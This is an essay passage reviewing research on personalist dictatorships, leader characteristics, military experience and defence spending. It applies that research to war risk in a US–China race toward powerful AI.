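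Weeks measured personal rule using answers that the political scientist Barbara Geddes had collected about each regime. The questions include whether people need the leader's favor to reach high office, whether the top party body merely approves the leader's decisions, and whether the leader personally controls the security forces. Weeks used other questions, such as whether officers hold cabinet posts unrelated to defense, to separate military regimes from civilian ones.

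In *Strongmen and Straw Men*, bosses and strongmen started significantly more disputes than machines (civilian regimes with powerful insiders), and juntas also started more. The most surprising result is that machines were no more belligerent overall than democracies.

Weeks extended the research in a 2014 book, *Dictators at War and Peace*, and found that machine regimes won their wars about as often as democracies. Bosses and strongmen lost more often, yet they were far more likely than other leaders to stay in office after a defeat. That supports the idea that personalist rulers take bad risks because they can stay in power if they lose, although regimes strong enough to outlast a defeat may differ from others in ways unrelated to war.

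In an earlier study, *Dictatorial Peace?*, Peceny, Beer and Sanchez-Terry (2002) asked whether autocracies of the same kind keep the peace with each other, as democracies do. They found no war since 1945 between two personalist dictators or between two military regimes, but these pairs got into militarized disputes about as often as mixed pairs. Single-party regimes had fought each other, as China and Vietnam did in 1979, but got into fewer disputes with each other than mixed pairs did once the researchers accounted for other influences. Peceny and colleagues concluded that there was no clear dictatorial counterpart to the democratic peace.

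That study counted who took part in disputes, which is weak evidence of who started them. A follow-up, *Peaceful Parties and Puzzling Personalists* (Peceny and Beer, 2003), examined which side started disputes between single-party and personalist regimes, and found that single-party regimes were significantly less likely to do so.

Revolutions produce some of the most aggressive personal rulers because they bring ambitious people to power and destroy the institutions that might have restrained them. Colgan and Weeks (2015) find that states are especially prone to conflict after a revolution that produces a personalist dictatorship. Saddam Hussein's Iraq and Muammar Qaddafi's Libya fit that pattern. Xi Jinping rose through an established party rather than a revolution, so he lacks one of the features that made those regimes so dangerous.

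### Does personal rule cause the conflict?

Dangerous regions might produce both military rulers and wars. Douglas Gibler traces large armies to disputed borders, and those armies can take over the government. Kim (2016), in *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?*, found that military regimes were more likely to emerge and last in countries with territorial rivals. Once he accounted for those rivalries, military regimes no longer started more disputes than civilian autocracies.

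This result weakens the part of Weeks's theory about soldiers but supports the part about personal power. In Kim's analysis, civilian personalist regimes were consistently the most belligerent and monarchies the most peaceful. Civilians govern China and Russia, so whether insiders can restrain the leader matters more there than whether the leader has served in the military.

Conflict can also create personal rule. *The onset of civil armed conflicts and personalization of power in dictatorships* (2026) argues that the outbreak of a civil war gives a dictator a chance to take more power by changing what his colleagues want and can do. An international crisis might have the same effect, since colleagues who would normally resist a leader may decide that it is a bad time for a power struggle. A study that compares personalist and other regimes year by year could then mistake some effects of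 conflict for its causes.

Reviewers of Weeks's book also raise several objections to its categories in Reiter, Downes and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7* (2016). Counting each country once per year, Alex Weisiger finds 627 cases of machines, 584 of strongmen, 548 of bosses and 294 of juntas. Another 1,475 cases come from new or unstable regimes, and 1,446 from stable autocracies that fit none of the four types in the data. The four types therefore cover only about 41 percent of the cases. Iran after 1979 might reasonably count as a machine because its clerics can hold a leader to account, and so might the Gulf monarchies, where the royal family can depose a king. Nobody knows whether including them would change the results.

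The evidence on juntas is especially thin. They fought eight wars in the data and lost three, but Japan fought four of the eight. Weisiger notes that if Weeks had treated Japan's wars as a single lost war, juntas would look about as unsuccessful as personalist rulers.

Japan also shows how hard it can be to say who holds power. In 1931 its army in Manchuria defied the prime minister's orders and started a war. The army and navy could each bring down a government by withdrawing their minister. Alexander Downes argues that Japan was a civilian government with a military audience, a type missing from the table above, and that such governments are more aggressive because a prime minister may lose office for opposing a war. Weeks replies in the same roundtable that she classifies a constrained regime by the people who can punish the leader, so a civilian prime minister who answers to generals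 counts as leading a junta. That answers the objection in principle, but a researcher still has to find out whom the leader fears, and appearances can mislead. Downes points out that Weeks lists Nasser in 1967 as a strongman whom nobody could restrain, although his military chief, Abdel Hakim Amer, sent troops into the Sinai without consulting him.

A leader may even start a war because insiders are powerful. Hein Goemans makes this argument about General Leopoldo Galtieri, who led the Argentine junta that seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and who went to prison after losing the war. The head of the navy had supported Galtieri's rise on the condition that he act on the islands. Between 1945 and 1982, about 38 percent of South American leaders who lost office did so irregularly, for example in a coup, and 76 percent of those suffered exile, prison or death. Among leaders who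 left in the regular way, only about 10 percent were exiled. A leader facing those odds might gamble on a war to keep his colleagues loyal.

Leaders are usually more cautious when insiders can remove them, but a leader who already expects to be overthrown has less to lose from a war. Both effects matter when interpreting a purge or a palace rivalry.

### How far the findings reach great powers

Most of the autocracies in these studies were small or middling states. More than 60 percent of the machine years come from communist countries, and Weisiger wondered whether communist ideology had made these regimes cautious, since leaders who believe history is on their side can wait. His preliminary check suggested otherwise, because the restraint seemed to come mainly from non-communist machines such as Mexico, Kenya, Tanzania and Malaysia.

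That check supports Weeks's theory but makes it less useful for judging China. Mexico had little reason to challenge a great power, regardless of who could remove its president. If the peaceful record of machine regimes depends mainly on countries like Mexico, it is weaker evidence about a nuclear-armed communist state with a claim to Taiwan.

The few great-power cases offer some support for the theory. Mao Zedong, whom nobody could restrain by the 1950s, sent troops into Korea despite many colleagues' doubts, and later fought India and clashed with the Soviet Union. Weeks generally classifies China after Mao's death in 1976 as a machine. China invaded Vietnam in 1979 and fought border battles there into the 1980s, but it has not fought a war since. This change fits the theory, but it also fits China's decision, made at about the same time, to grow rich through foreign trade.

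The Soviet case fits this pattern less well. Khrushchev led a machine, a civilian regime whose elites could remove the leader, and still put missiles in Cuba. His colleagues did punish him, but only two years after the danger had passed. In a fast-moving crisis over AI, punishment would come too late, so the prospect of it would have to restrain the leader in advance.

### Personal rulers and nuclear weapons

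A state close to its first nuclear weapon is probably the nearest historical parallel to a state close to very powerful AI. Personalist dictators seem particularly likely to want nuclear weapons, because few of their officials can object to the cost or the risk of sanctions, and because a small nuclear force can deter foreign enemies without the large, capable army that might overthrow the ruler.

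Personal rule can make it harder to build nuclear weapons. In *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, Braut-Hegghammer studies Iraq and Libya as personalist regimes, in which leaders dominate decisions at the expense of formal state institutions. Saddam Hussein's program made substantial progress before the 1991 Gulf War, while Qaddafi's made little in three decades before he gave it up in 2003. A ruler who weakens ministries and promotes people for loyalty may lack the officials needed to run a difficult project or to report that it is failing.

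The parallel with Libya's weapons program is weaker for AI because private companies do most of the development. A personal ruler in Beijing can use models that Alibaba or Moonshot builds, whereas Qaddafi had to create a weapons program from nothing. China's government is also far more capable than Qaddafi's was.

Political scientists disagree about how leadership interacts with *nuclear latency*, the ability to build a nuclear bomb quickly. One line of research finds that hawkish leaders start more disputes than dovish ones in states without this ability, but that the difference disappears in states with it. Another finds that states with nuclear latency start fewer conflicts when other people or institutions can veto the leader's decisions. Both could be true if the prospect of a bomb makes doves bolder and hawks more patient, while vetoes restrain both.

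Leaders could treat AI differently from nuclear weapons. A state can stay close to building a nuclear bomb for decades, as Japan has, and keep most of the benefit. A government that stopped just short of superintelligence might lose its position within months if a rival continued, so it would have less reason to be patient.

### China under Xi

After Mao, China's leaders tried to prevent anyone from ruling as he had. The 1982 constitution limited the president to two terms, and the party later managed two fairly orderly changes of leader. Xi has undone much of this. In March 2018 the legislature abolished the presidential term limit by 2,958 votes to 2. The change was partly symbolic, since the more powerful post of party leader had never had a formal limit, but it showed potential rivals that he meant to stay. In October 2022 he took a third term as party leader and filled the party's top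 committee with allies.

His control of the armed forces has gone further. After the 2022 party congress, seven men, including Xi, sat on the Central Military Commission, which commands the forces. By the end of January 2026 the party had expelled or opened investigations into five of them. That left Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who had made his career in political work and discipline. Those under investigation included Zhang Youxia, the senior general, who had fought in Vietnam and whom outsiders had long considered close to Xi.

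Xi now looks more like a boss than the leader of a machine when judged by the questions in Geddes's data. People need his favor to reach the top, and he can remove the commanders of the security forces. But the party still holds its congresses on schedule and runs the country through a large bureaucracy that Saddam Hussein never had. It is harder to tell whether the Politburo only approves Xi's decisions, because its debates are secret. Outsiders can also misjudge how secure a leader is, as most did with Khrushchev until the week he fell.

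In his introduction to the 2016 roundtable, Dan Reiter concluded from Weeks's work that if China is a machine, it should generally be unlikely to start dangerous disputes over Taiwan or the South China Sea. That conclusion depends on a classification made before most of these changes, so anyone who accepted it then has reason to be more worried now. Under Xi, China has put more military pressure on Taiwan and the Philippines, and its soldiers fought a deadly border clash with India in 2020, but it has not gone to war.

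The purges could make war less likely for a few years and more likely after that. Downes notes that *coup-proofing*, which means protecting a ruler from the army through measures such as replacing able officers with loyal ones, weakens an army in battle. New commanders who fear investigation are poorly placed to attempt an invasion across a hundred miles of sea, and also to tell Xi that it would fail.

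### Russia's decision to invade Ukraine

Vladimir Putin's decision to invade Ukraine in February 2022 shows how advice can fail under a boss. Three days before the invasion, Russian television showed Putin asking senior officials one by one whether Russia should recognize two breakaway regions of Ukraine as independent. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, hesitated. Putin told him to speak plainly, and Naryshkin became so flustered that he endorsed annexing the regions instead. Many senior officials seem to have learned of the full invasion only when it began.

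Russian forces expected to take Kyiv quickly but had to retreat within six weeks. American officials said in spring 2022 that Putin's advisers were too afraid to tell him how badly the war was going. Goemans says in the roundtable that sycophants may keep a personalist leader from hearing information that contradicts his beliefs. This worsens the usual problem of private information, because the leader can be wrong about his own army as well as the enemy's.

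But American officials, who had no reason to fear Putin, made much the same mistake in thinking that Kyiv might fall within days. Better advice might not have stopped him anyway. Reuters later reported that, as the war began, his envoy Dmitry Kozak told him of a provisional deal to keep Ukraine out of NATO, and that Putin rejected it. The Kremlin denied the report. If the report is true, Putin wanted more than the security guarantee he had demanded in public.

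Bad intelligence and wishful thinking are common to every kind of government. Soviet leaders also blundered under collective rule when a few members of the Politburo decided in December 1979 to invade Afghanistan over the objections of senior generals. Soviet troops stayed for nine years. In 2003 the elected governments of the United States and Britain invaded Iraq because of weapons of mass destruction that Iraq did not have.

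Personal rule seems to have mattered more after the first mistake. When the attack on Kyiv failed, nobody in Moscow could replace Putin with someone who was free to blame him and withdraw. He survived a mutiny by the Wagner mercenary group in June 2023 and took another term after a tightly controlled election in March 2024. American voters reelected George W. Bush in 2004 despite the war in Iraq, but they gave the opposition control of Congress two years later and elected a critic of the war as president in 2008.

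### Personal power in the United States

An elected leader can hold a great deal of personal power without running a personalist regime, because voters, courts, a legislature and the leader's own party can still constrain what the leader does. Whether this is true of the United States depends on how strong those constraints remain.

Organizations that rate democracies agree that American democracy has weakened during Donald Trump's second term, but disagree on how much. Bright Line Watch, a group of American political scientists, asks hundreds of colleagues to rate it from 0 to 100. The average rating fell from 67 after the November 2024 election to 55 in February 2025. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden stopped classifying the United States as a liberal democracy in its March 2026 report, citing the concentration of power in the presidency. The Polity project, which scores governments from −10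 to 10, judged the country most harshly, lowering its score by eight points and placing it on the edge of autocracy.

Polity's rating seems too harsh for a country where the opposition can still win elections and judges still rule against the president. Expert ratings also depend partly on the experts' politics, and American political scientists lean heavily toward the Democrats. Still, three projects with different methods all found a large decline.

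None of these scores measures who could stop a president from ordering an attack. Congress was a weak check long before Trump. Truman entered the Korean War without its authorization, and Trump bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 without asking it for a vote. The strikes on Iran are the closest recent precedent for an attack on a rival's AI program, though Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

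Advisers may restrain a president more than Congress does. Mark Esper, a defense secretary in Trump's first term, wrote that Trump asked in 2020 about firing missiles at drug laboratories in Mexico and that he talked Trump out of it. In February 2025 Trump dismissed General Charles Q. Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, along with other senior officers. Presidents have the right to choose their commanders, and a dismissal does not prove that the next general will be afraid to disagree. But one of Geddes's questions about dictatorships is whether high office depends on the leader's personal favor, and at the top of the American government it depends on that more than it did in 2020.

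The two-term limit ends a US president's power on a fixed date, which no rule now does for Xi. It also frees a second-term president from having to seek re-election. Congress could impeach such a president over a disastrous war, but conviction requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which has never removed a president.

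## How much individual leaders matter

In June 1940 Benito Mussolini took Italy into the Second World War on Germany's side, while Francisco Franco kept Spain out. Both were dictators on good terms with Hitler, so the difference may have been that Franco was more cautious. But Spain was hungry and nearly bankrupt after its recent civil war, and another Spanish ruler might have kept it out too.

To measure a leader's effect, researchers have to estimate what the country would have done at the same moment under someone else, and the answer depends on who that other person is. Ellis, Stam and Horowitz (2016), in *What Motivates Leaders To Go To War?*, give the example of the American election of 2000, which put George W. Bush rather than Al Gore in charge of the response to the September 11 attacks. Gore criticized the plan to invade Iraq in 2002, so Bush's effect looks large. But the political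 scientist Frank Harvey argues that Gore would have faced the same intelligence and much the same pressure, and would probably have gone to war too. John McCain, who lost the Republican nomination to Bush, supported the invasion, so Bush's effect on Iraq may be close to zero when compared with him.

Comparing many leaders doesn't solve the problem, because dangerous times may bring hawkish leaders to power. Suppose half of all periods are tense, with a 20 percent chance of war, and half are calm, with a 2 percent chance. Hawks and doves behave identically in office, but voters choose a hawk 80 percent of the time in tense periods and 20 percent of the time in calm ones. Countries then go to war 16.4 percent of the time under hawks and 5.6 percent under doves, so hawks look about three times as dangerous even though they have no effect on the risk of war.

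### Assassinations and close elections

Researchers can get around this problem when luck decides who governs. John F. Kennedy was shot and killed in November 1963, while Ronald Reagan survived being shot in March 1981 after the bullet stopped about an inch from his heart. Assassination attempts on leaders are more common in troubled countries, but whether they succeed is largely chance.

In a 2009 study, the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken examined 298 assassination attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, comparing what followed the 59 that succeeded with what followed the failures. Countries whose autocrat died were about 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy than countries whose autocrat survived. The results on war were weaker. A leader's death tended to intensify small conflicts already under way, and there was some sign that it shortened large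 ones.

An assassination can also cause panic or anger, so the study cannot fully separate those effects from the effect of losing a particular leader. Averages can hide leader effects. If half of the dead leaders were more warlike than their successors and half were less so, the average change could be zero even though every one of them mattered. In an earlier study (2005), Jones and Olken avoided this problem by testing whether economic growth changed unusually much, in either direction, after a leader died of natural causes or in an accident. It did in autocracies, but they found no clear effect in democracies.

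Close elections offer another test. If a candidate wins by a few thousand votes, bad weather or a late scandal could have changed the result, so countries where one kind of candidate barely won should resemble countries where that kind barely lost. *Leader age and international conflict* (Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager, 2024) examines close national elections between candidates of very different ages and finds that countries were much less likely to engage in military conflict when the older candidate won. The difference was larger when a president's party also controlled the legislature, which suggests leaders matter more when they face less opposition.

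Horowitz, Rose McDermott and Stam had earlier found the reverse in *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations*, which covers more than 100,000 pairs of states between 1875 and 2002. Older leaders were generally more likely to start and escalate militarized disputes. In personalist regimes, however, the relative risk fell with age. Bertoli and colleagues point out that voters who expect a conflict may prefer older leaders, which would make age look dangerous even if it is not. Their own design removes that problem, so it deserves more weight for democracies, but it cannot be used on countries without competitive elections, such as China.

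It also doesn't isolate the effect of age. Older candidates may have more experience or different allies, and a young candidate who does as well as a famous older opponent may be unusually bold. Voters choosing between candidates can ignore this, but it matters a great deal for predicting whether Xi Jinping will become more cautious as he gets older.

The American election of 2024 shows how little we can learn about one person from an average. Donald Trump was 78 and Kamala Harris was 60. The close-election study would suggest that Trump's victory made conflict less likely, and the earlier study would suggest that it made conflict more likely. The United States has since fought a war with Iran, but this does not show which study is right about the election, because nobody knows what Harris would have done.

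Monarchies provide some of the few natural experiments on unelected rulers. The sex of a king's first child was random and affected whether a queen later ruled. Oeindrila Dube and S. P. Harish used this to study European states between 1480 and 1913, and found that states ruled by queens were at war more often than those ruled by kings. Kings and queens had much more personal power than most modern presidents, so a change of leader may have a smaller effect today.

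### Soldiers and rebels

Horowitz and Stam collected the life histories of more than 2,500 leaders to see which experiences were associated with conflict. In *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders*, they single out as risky those who served in the military without seeing combat. Such leaders are familiar with force but have never risked death in battle. Emperor Wilhelm II of Germany was one. Former rebels are another risky group, because they have already taken a dangerous gamble and survived.

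A draft of the study gives the size of these differences. The estimated chance that a country started a militarized dispute in a given year was:

| Leader's background | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| No military service | 12% |
| Military service with combat | 13% |
| Former rebel | 17% |
| Military service without combat | 18% |
| Former rebel with military service but no combat | 24% |

Nearly all the effect of service without combat came from severe autocracies, where it raised the chance of a dispute by about 15 percentage points. Elsewhere the increase was about 1 point, too small to distinguish from zero. The likely reason, according to Ellis and colleagues, is that autocrats usually face weaker constraints, so their attitude to risk has more influence on what the country does.

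Countries might be more likely to choose these leaders in dangerous times, so Horowitz and Stam also looked at leaders who took office through regular procedures after a predecessor died of natural causes. In this group, military service without combat was still associated with more disputes. Service with combat was too, though less clearly, and the difference between the two was no longer large compared with the uncertainty. The evidence that combat makes leaders cautious is therefore weaker than the main results suggest.

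Xi wore a uniform for about three years around 1980 as an aide to a senior defense official, and he never saw combat. If that counts as military service, he belongs to one of the riskier groups, in the kind of regime where that background matters most. Trump never served. This is only a small reason to worry about Xi. With an 18 percent yearly chance of starting a dispute, about four years in five pass without one, and most disputes are far short of war. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, a review of the book that grew out of this research, compares the book's predictions to weather forecasts. Jimmy Carter also served without seeing combat, on submarines, and few people consider him an aggressive president.

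A leader's background may also affect which weapons they want. Fuhrmann and Horowitz link rebel experience to the spread of nuclear weapons in *When Leaders Matter* (2013), and advise officials to be especially worried when a former rebel rules a state (2015). Mao Zedong, for example, spent two decades as a rebel before taking power in 1949, and started China's nuclear program in 1955.

### Kennedy, Johnson and the Chinese bomb

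Two presidents faced Mao's nuclear program within four years, which makes the American response one of the best tests of whether a leader's beliefs matter. The political scientist Rachel Whitlark argues that leaders enter office with settled views about how dangerous the spread of nuclear weapons is and whether they could deter a particular country that acquired them, and that leaders who are pessimistic on both counts are more willing to consider preventive war. Whitlark looks for these views in what leaders said before taking office, because presidents may later change what they say they believe to fit a policy.

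Kennedy was pessimistic about the spread of nuclear weapons. In a televised debate in October 1960, he warned that 10, 15 or 20 countries, including China, might be able to build them by the end of 1964. As president, he had officials study ways to stop China, such as air strikes and sabotage. In July 1963, he told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese program or accept American action against it, but Khrushchev was not interested. That September, Kennedy and his aides discussed commando raids on Chinese nuclear sites with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler.

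Lyndon Johnson, who became president when Kennedy died in November 1963, was less alarmed than Kennedy by the prospect of a Chinese bomb. A State Department study in April 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance enough to justify great risks. In September, Johnson and his senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. They were still willing to consider joint action with Moscow, but the Soviet ambassador took a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested its first bomb on October 16.

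Comparing Kennedy with Johnson isolates the leader's influence unusually well in some ways. Johnson kept Kennedy's secretaries of state and defense and his national security adviser, so many of the same people advised both presidents. He also took office because of an assassination that had nothing to do with China. Under a purely structural theory, which explains policy by power and geography, the two presidents should have seen China's nuclear program in much the same way.

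But neither of them attacked. Kennedy died eleven months before the test, and a president who asks for plans and sounds out a rival may still decide against war. Circumstances had also changed by 1964. Moscow had already turned down one approach, and Johnson was running for election as the candidate of restraint against Barry Goldwater. The case therefore supports the claim that beliefs affect how seriously a leader considers preventive war, but no one knows whether Kennedy would have ordered a strike if he had lived.

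American intelligence on China's nuclear program was poor. In late August 1964, analysts estimated that China would not test a bomb until after the end of the year, but it did so within two months. They had also expected a plutonium bomb, but China used enriched uranium, so an attack on the plant they suspected might have missed the one that supplied the uranium. Such uncertainty leaves room for a president's own beliefs to influence the decision. A president deciding whether to attack a rival's AI program would probably know even less about it.

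### Gorbachev and the end of an arms race

Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985, when the Politburo chose him over older and more conservative colleagues. In 1987 he and Reagan signed a treaty that eliminated all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and Gorbachev accepted foreign inspectors at Soviet bases. In December 1988 he announced that he would cut the armed forces by half a million men without asking for anything in return. The following year he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall.

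The structural explanation is that Gorbachev had little choice but to retreat. By most estimates the Soviet military consumed at least 15 percent of the country's output, growth had nearly stopped, and the Soviet Union was falling behind in computing. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that these pressures explain most of the retreat, and that many conservative officials also accepted the need for it. The selection problem also arises here, because the same pressures may explain why Gorbachev was chosen. The Politburo might have preferred another cautious old man if the economy had been growing.

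Economic decline explains some of Gorbachev's decisions better than others. Soldiers are expensive, so a poorer country had good reason to cut its army. Existing medium-range missiles cost much less to keep, and a leader short of money might have relied on them more. The economy was also weak in 1983, when Soviet negotiators under Yuri Andropov walked out of the missile talks. North Korea has since continued to arm despite being far poorer than the Soviet Union was.

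The attempted coup of August 1991 also suggests that Gorbachev himself mattered. His defense minister, his vice president and the head of the KGB all took part, mainly to stop the Soviet Union from breaking up. Any of them might have led the country in his place, and they probably would not have accepted the loss of Eastern Europe as calmly as he did. Decline would probably have forced any Soviet leader to make some cuts, but Gorbachev seems to have made them faster, larger and more generous to the other side.

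Gorbachev also needed Reagan, who disliked nuclear weapons far more than most of his advisers did. Ending an arms race by treaty usually takes two willing leaders, even though one leader can start it. A cautious Chinese leader would therefore achieve much less in an AI race if the American president wanted to win. When Gorbachev gave up missiles, he knew that the Soviet Union could still destroy the United States. A leader who abandoned superintelligence while a rival continued might have no comparable deterrent.

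### Dangerous personalities

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), Althaus and Baumann cite Gorbachev as an example of a fairly benevolent person who rose to the top of an autocracy. Most of the essay is about leaders they call *malevolent*, who have very high levels of at least some of the four personality traits that psychologists call the *dark tetrad*. Narcissists have an inflated sense of their own importance and crave admiration. Psychopaths are bold, callous and often impulsive. Machiavellians manipulate and deceive people to get what they want, and sadists enjoy causing pain.

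Althaus and Baumann argue that malevolent leaders make great-power war and arms races over AI more likely. Such people want power more than most and are often good at getting it. Once in office, they are more inclined to take extreme risks and make threats, and less inclined to bargain peacefully. A malevolent person in charge of an AI project might also ignore warnings that the system was unsafe. If the project succeeded, that person might be able to rule permanently.

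The evidence linking malevolent leaders to risks such as war comes partly from psychological research on ordinary people and partly from the lives of dictators such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao. A study of American presidents also found that those who scored higher for altruism were less likely to use military force. Althaus and Baumann, who argue for this link, are only somewhat confident in it and call the evidence fairly weak. They also see a bias in the historical record, because biographers look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm.

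Some cruel leaders were careful abroad. Joseph Stalin killed millions of his own people, but when American and British aircraft broke his blockade of Berlin in 1948 and 1949, he did not have them shot down. He refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1949, and when he agreed to one the next year, he kept Soviet ground troops out and disguised the Soviet pilots. He was much less careful with weaker neighbors, and invaded Finland in 1939. Francisco Franco had tens of thousands of prisoners executed but kept Spain out of the Second World War.

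These cases suggest that cruelty and recklessness are partly separate. Althaus and Baumann regard callous people with good self-control as more dangerous than impulsive ones, because they are better at winning power and hiding their callousness. That may be true of tyranny, but impulsive leaders could be more dangerous when the risk is war between nuclear powers, since a calculating tyrant who wants to survive is easier to deter.

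Narcissism is perhaps the most worrying of the four traits in a race to superintelligence. *What is malevolence?*, a later essay on the same subject, says that dark traits are compatible with sincere moral beliefs, and some narcissists think that only they can save the world. A leader like that would find losing to a rival intolerable and would see little reason to share control after winning.

### Screening

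Althaus and Baumann want researchers to develop tests of these traits that people cannot cheat. It is easy to lie on questionnaires, so they suggest interviewing former colleagues or, if the science improves, scanning people's brains for signs of pleasure at others' pain. Institutions could then screen candidates for very powerful jobs, much as governments already investigate people who need a top-secret clearance. In its profile *Risks from malevolent actors*, the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours knows of very little work on this idea and considers the size of the problem unclear.

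Even a good test would wrongly flag many people. *What is malevolence?* puts psychopathy at about 2 percent or more of the general population. Suppose a test catches 90 percent of psychopaths and clears 90 percent of everyone else. Among 1,000 candidates, it would catch 18 of the 20 psychopaths but also flag 98 other people, so about five in six of those flagged would not be psychopaths. If psychopathy were five times as common among people who seek high office, half of those flagged would still not be psychopaths. Such a test might justify looking more closely at a candidate, but it would hardly justify barring them from office.

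Diagnosis from a distance is much less reliable. In 1964 the magazine *Fact* asked American psychiatrists whether Goldwater was psychologically fit to be president, and 1,189 said he was not, without having examined him. Goldwater sued and won, and the American Psychiatric Association later told its members not to diagnose public figures they had not examined. Johnson had seemed the safer choice, but he sent combat troops to Vietnam a few months after beating Goldwater.

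Governments could also use screening against their opponents, as Althaus and Baumann acknowledge. The Soviet authorities locked up dissidents in psychiatric hospitals, among them Pyotr Grigorenko, a general who had criticized the leadership. Screening would matter most for rulers whom nobody can remove, but it is least likely to work on them because they also control the people who would run the test.

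They also suggest electing more women, since dark traits are more common in men. The record of European queens is a reason not to expect too much from this, although some may have been at war because neighbors thought them weak and attacked.

Voters and foreign governments can learn more from a leader's public record, including speeches. A political scientist at the University of Illinois Springfield describes a study that found that leaders who use hyper-nationalist, revenge-oriented language are more likely to start militarized disputes. But a leader may talk about revenge because a conflict is already developing.

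### When leaders matter most

A leader's character and beliefs have the most influence when few people can overrule them. The research on growth and the research on military service both found larger effects in autocracies, and even among democracies, electing an older candidate had a larger effect under united government. Fewer people can overrule Xi than Trump, although an American president can order a cyberattack or a missile strike with few others involved. Presidents have less control over how fast American companies work, so replacing a president might change the chance of an attack on a rival's AI program more than the speed of America's own.

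New technology also gives leaders more influence, because there are no settled rules for it. On August 10, 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Harry Truman ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his express permission. No law or doctrine required this, and presidents have kept control of nuclear weapons ever since. AI is at a similar stage. Governments have not agreed on what counts as an attack on an AI program, or on how close to superintelligence a rival may come before it becomes a threat. The first leaders to face these questions in a crisis could set precedents that bind their successors.

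Ambiguous evidence also gives leaders' existing beliefs more influence, as it did with Kennedy and Johnson. Experts disagree about how soon superintelligence will arrive, how decisive it would be and whether anyone could control it, so presidents and party leaders can find respectable expert support for almost any view they already hold.

How much an individual leader matters may depend on how much time there is to decide. For now, leaders can take months over export controls or an agreement to slow down AI development, which lets officials, companies and allies influence the result. A crisis over a sudden improvement in a rival's AI system might leave only days, and then much would depend on what the leader already believed and whom they trusted. With only a few minutes, the leader's influence may shrink again. A president woken by a report of incoming missiles mostly chooses from options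 that military planners wrote under earlier presidents.

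## How political systems arm and disarm

A leader in a crisis has to work with the weapons and plans that earlier governments paid for. A political system can therefore affect the risk of war through what it buys in peacetime, even if it has no influence on who attacks whom. A state can arm heavily without threatening anyone, as Switzerland did throughout the Cold War with an army that was very large for the country's size.

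### Military spending

Democracies have usually spent a smaller share of their resources on armed forces than autocracies. Fordham and Walker (2005), in *Kantian Liberalism, Regime Type, and Military Resource Allocation*, found this pattern in data from 1816 onward, although regime type was not necessarily the strongest influence on spending. *Bearing the Defense Burden, 1886-1989* reports the same pattern. Blum (2020), in *Democracy's Third Wave and National Defense Spending*, links the spread of democracy after 1972 to lower defense spending in a sample of 110 countries.

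These averages combine countries that faced very different levels of danger. *Democracy, external threat, and military spending* separates countries that faced a significant foreign threat between 1952 and 2000 from those that did not. Among countries without such a threat, democracies spent considerably less than autocracies, but among threatened countries they spent no less.

Comparing the average military spending of autocracies and democracies can mislead. In an invented example, every threatened country spends 5 percent of its income on defense, a safe autocracy spends 3 percent, and a safe democracy spends 2 percent. If 40 percent of autocracies and 20 percent of democracies face a threat, autocracies average 3.8 percent and democracies 2.6 percent. But that gap doesn't apply to the United States and China, because each regards the other as a serious threat, and threatened countries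 in the example spend the same share under either system. The actual gap between the two runs the other way. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that in 2024 the United States spent about 3.4 percent of its output on its military and China about 1.7 percent.

Taiwan fits poorly with the claim that threatened democracies arm as much as autocracies. Its defense budget shrank over two decades while China's grew at double-digit rates. *Threats, Alliances, and Electorates* attributes the decline partly to Taiwan's transition to democracy, because voters wanted the money spent on other things and more politicians gained the power to block an increase. Taiwan has raised its budget since then. It could also hope for American help, whereas the United States has no stronger ally to rely on.

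Defense budgets are a poor guide to an AI race in any case, since private companies pay for most AI development.

### Nuclear weapons and drones

*Making It Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2014) found that personalist regimes were substantially more likely than other regimes to pursue nuclear weapons. Researchers had long believed that regime type had almost no effect on which countries tried to build them, but they were comparing democracies with all autocracies together.

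Way and Weeks (2012), a draft paper covering 1946 to 2009, uses two lists of when nuclear programs began and ended. By the first list, personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 5.4 percent of their years and other regimes in 2.7 percent. By the second, the raw rates were further apart, at 7 and 2.1 percent. With the second list, the smallest of the four main estimates put personalist regimes' odds of pursuing nuclear weapons at about five times those of other regimes.

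A program that lasts thirty years counts thirty times in the raw rates, so a few stubborn rulers such as Muammar Qaddafi strongly affect the results. The statistical models account for this by including the time since a country last pursued the bomb. A larger limitation for great powers is that countries leave the data once they have nuclear weapons, so the study cannot show whether a personalist ruler who inherits an arsenal, as Xi Jinping did, builds it up faster than a committee would. Voters do not reliably restrain nuclear programs. Way and Weeks note that nuclear weapons have often been popular in France, India and Pakistan.

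Armed drones are a closer parallel to military AI. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, studied which countries pursued and obtained them between 1994 and 2019. Regime type made no significant difference until 2010. After that, autocracies became significantly more likely to seek and get drones, because China had begun exporting them, which eased supply mainly for autocracies. The change probably did not come from greater demand for weapons among autocrats. Military AI could spread in the same way if one great power sells it freely and the other restricts who can buy it.

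Governments' positions on limiting lethal autonomous weapons do not closely follow regime type. In November 2025, 156 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on these weapons, according to Vision of Humanity. The United States, Israel and Russia voted against it, and China abstained.

### Do arms races lead to war?

Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary in 1914, thought the arms race before the First World War had made the war inevitable. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* describes the opposite view of the Second World War, that it happened because Britain, France and the United States failed to arm more heavily than Germany, Italy and Japan.

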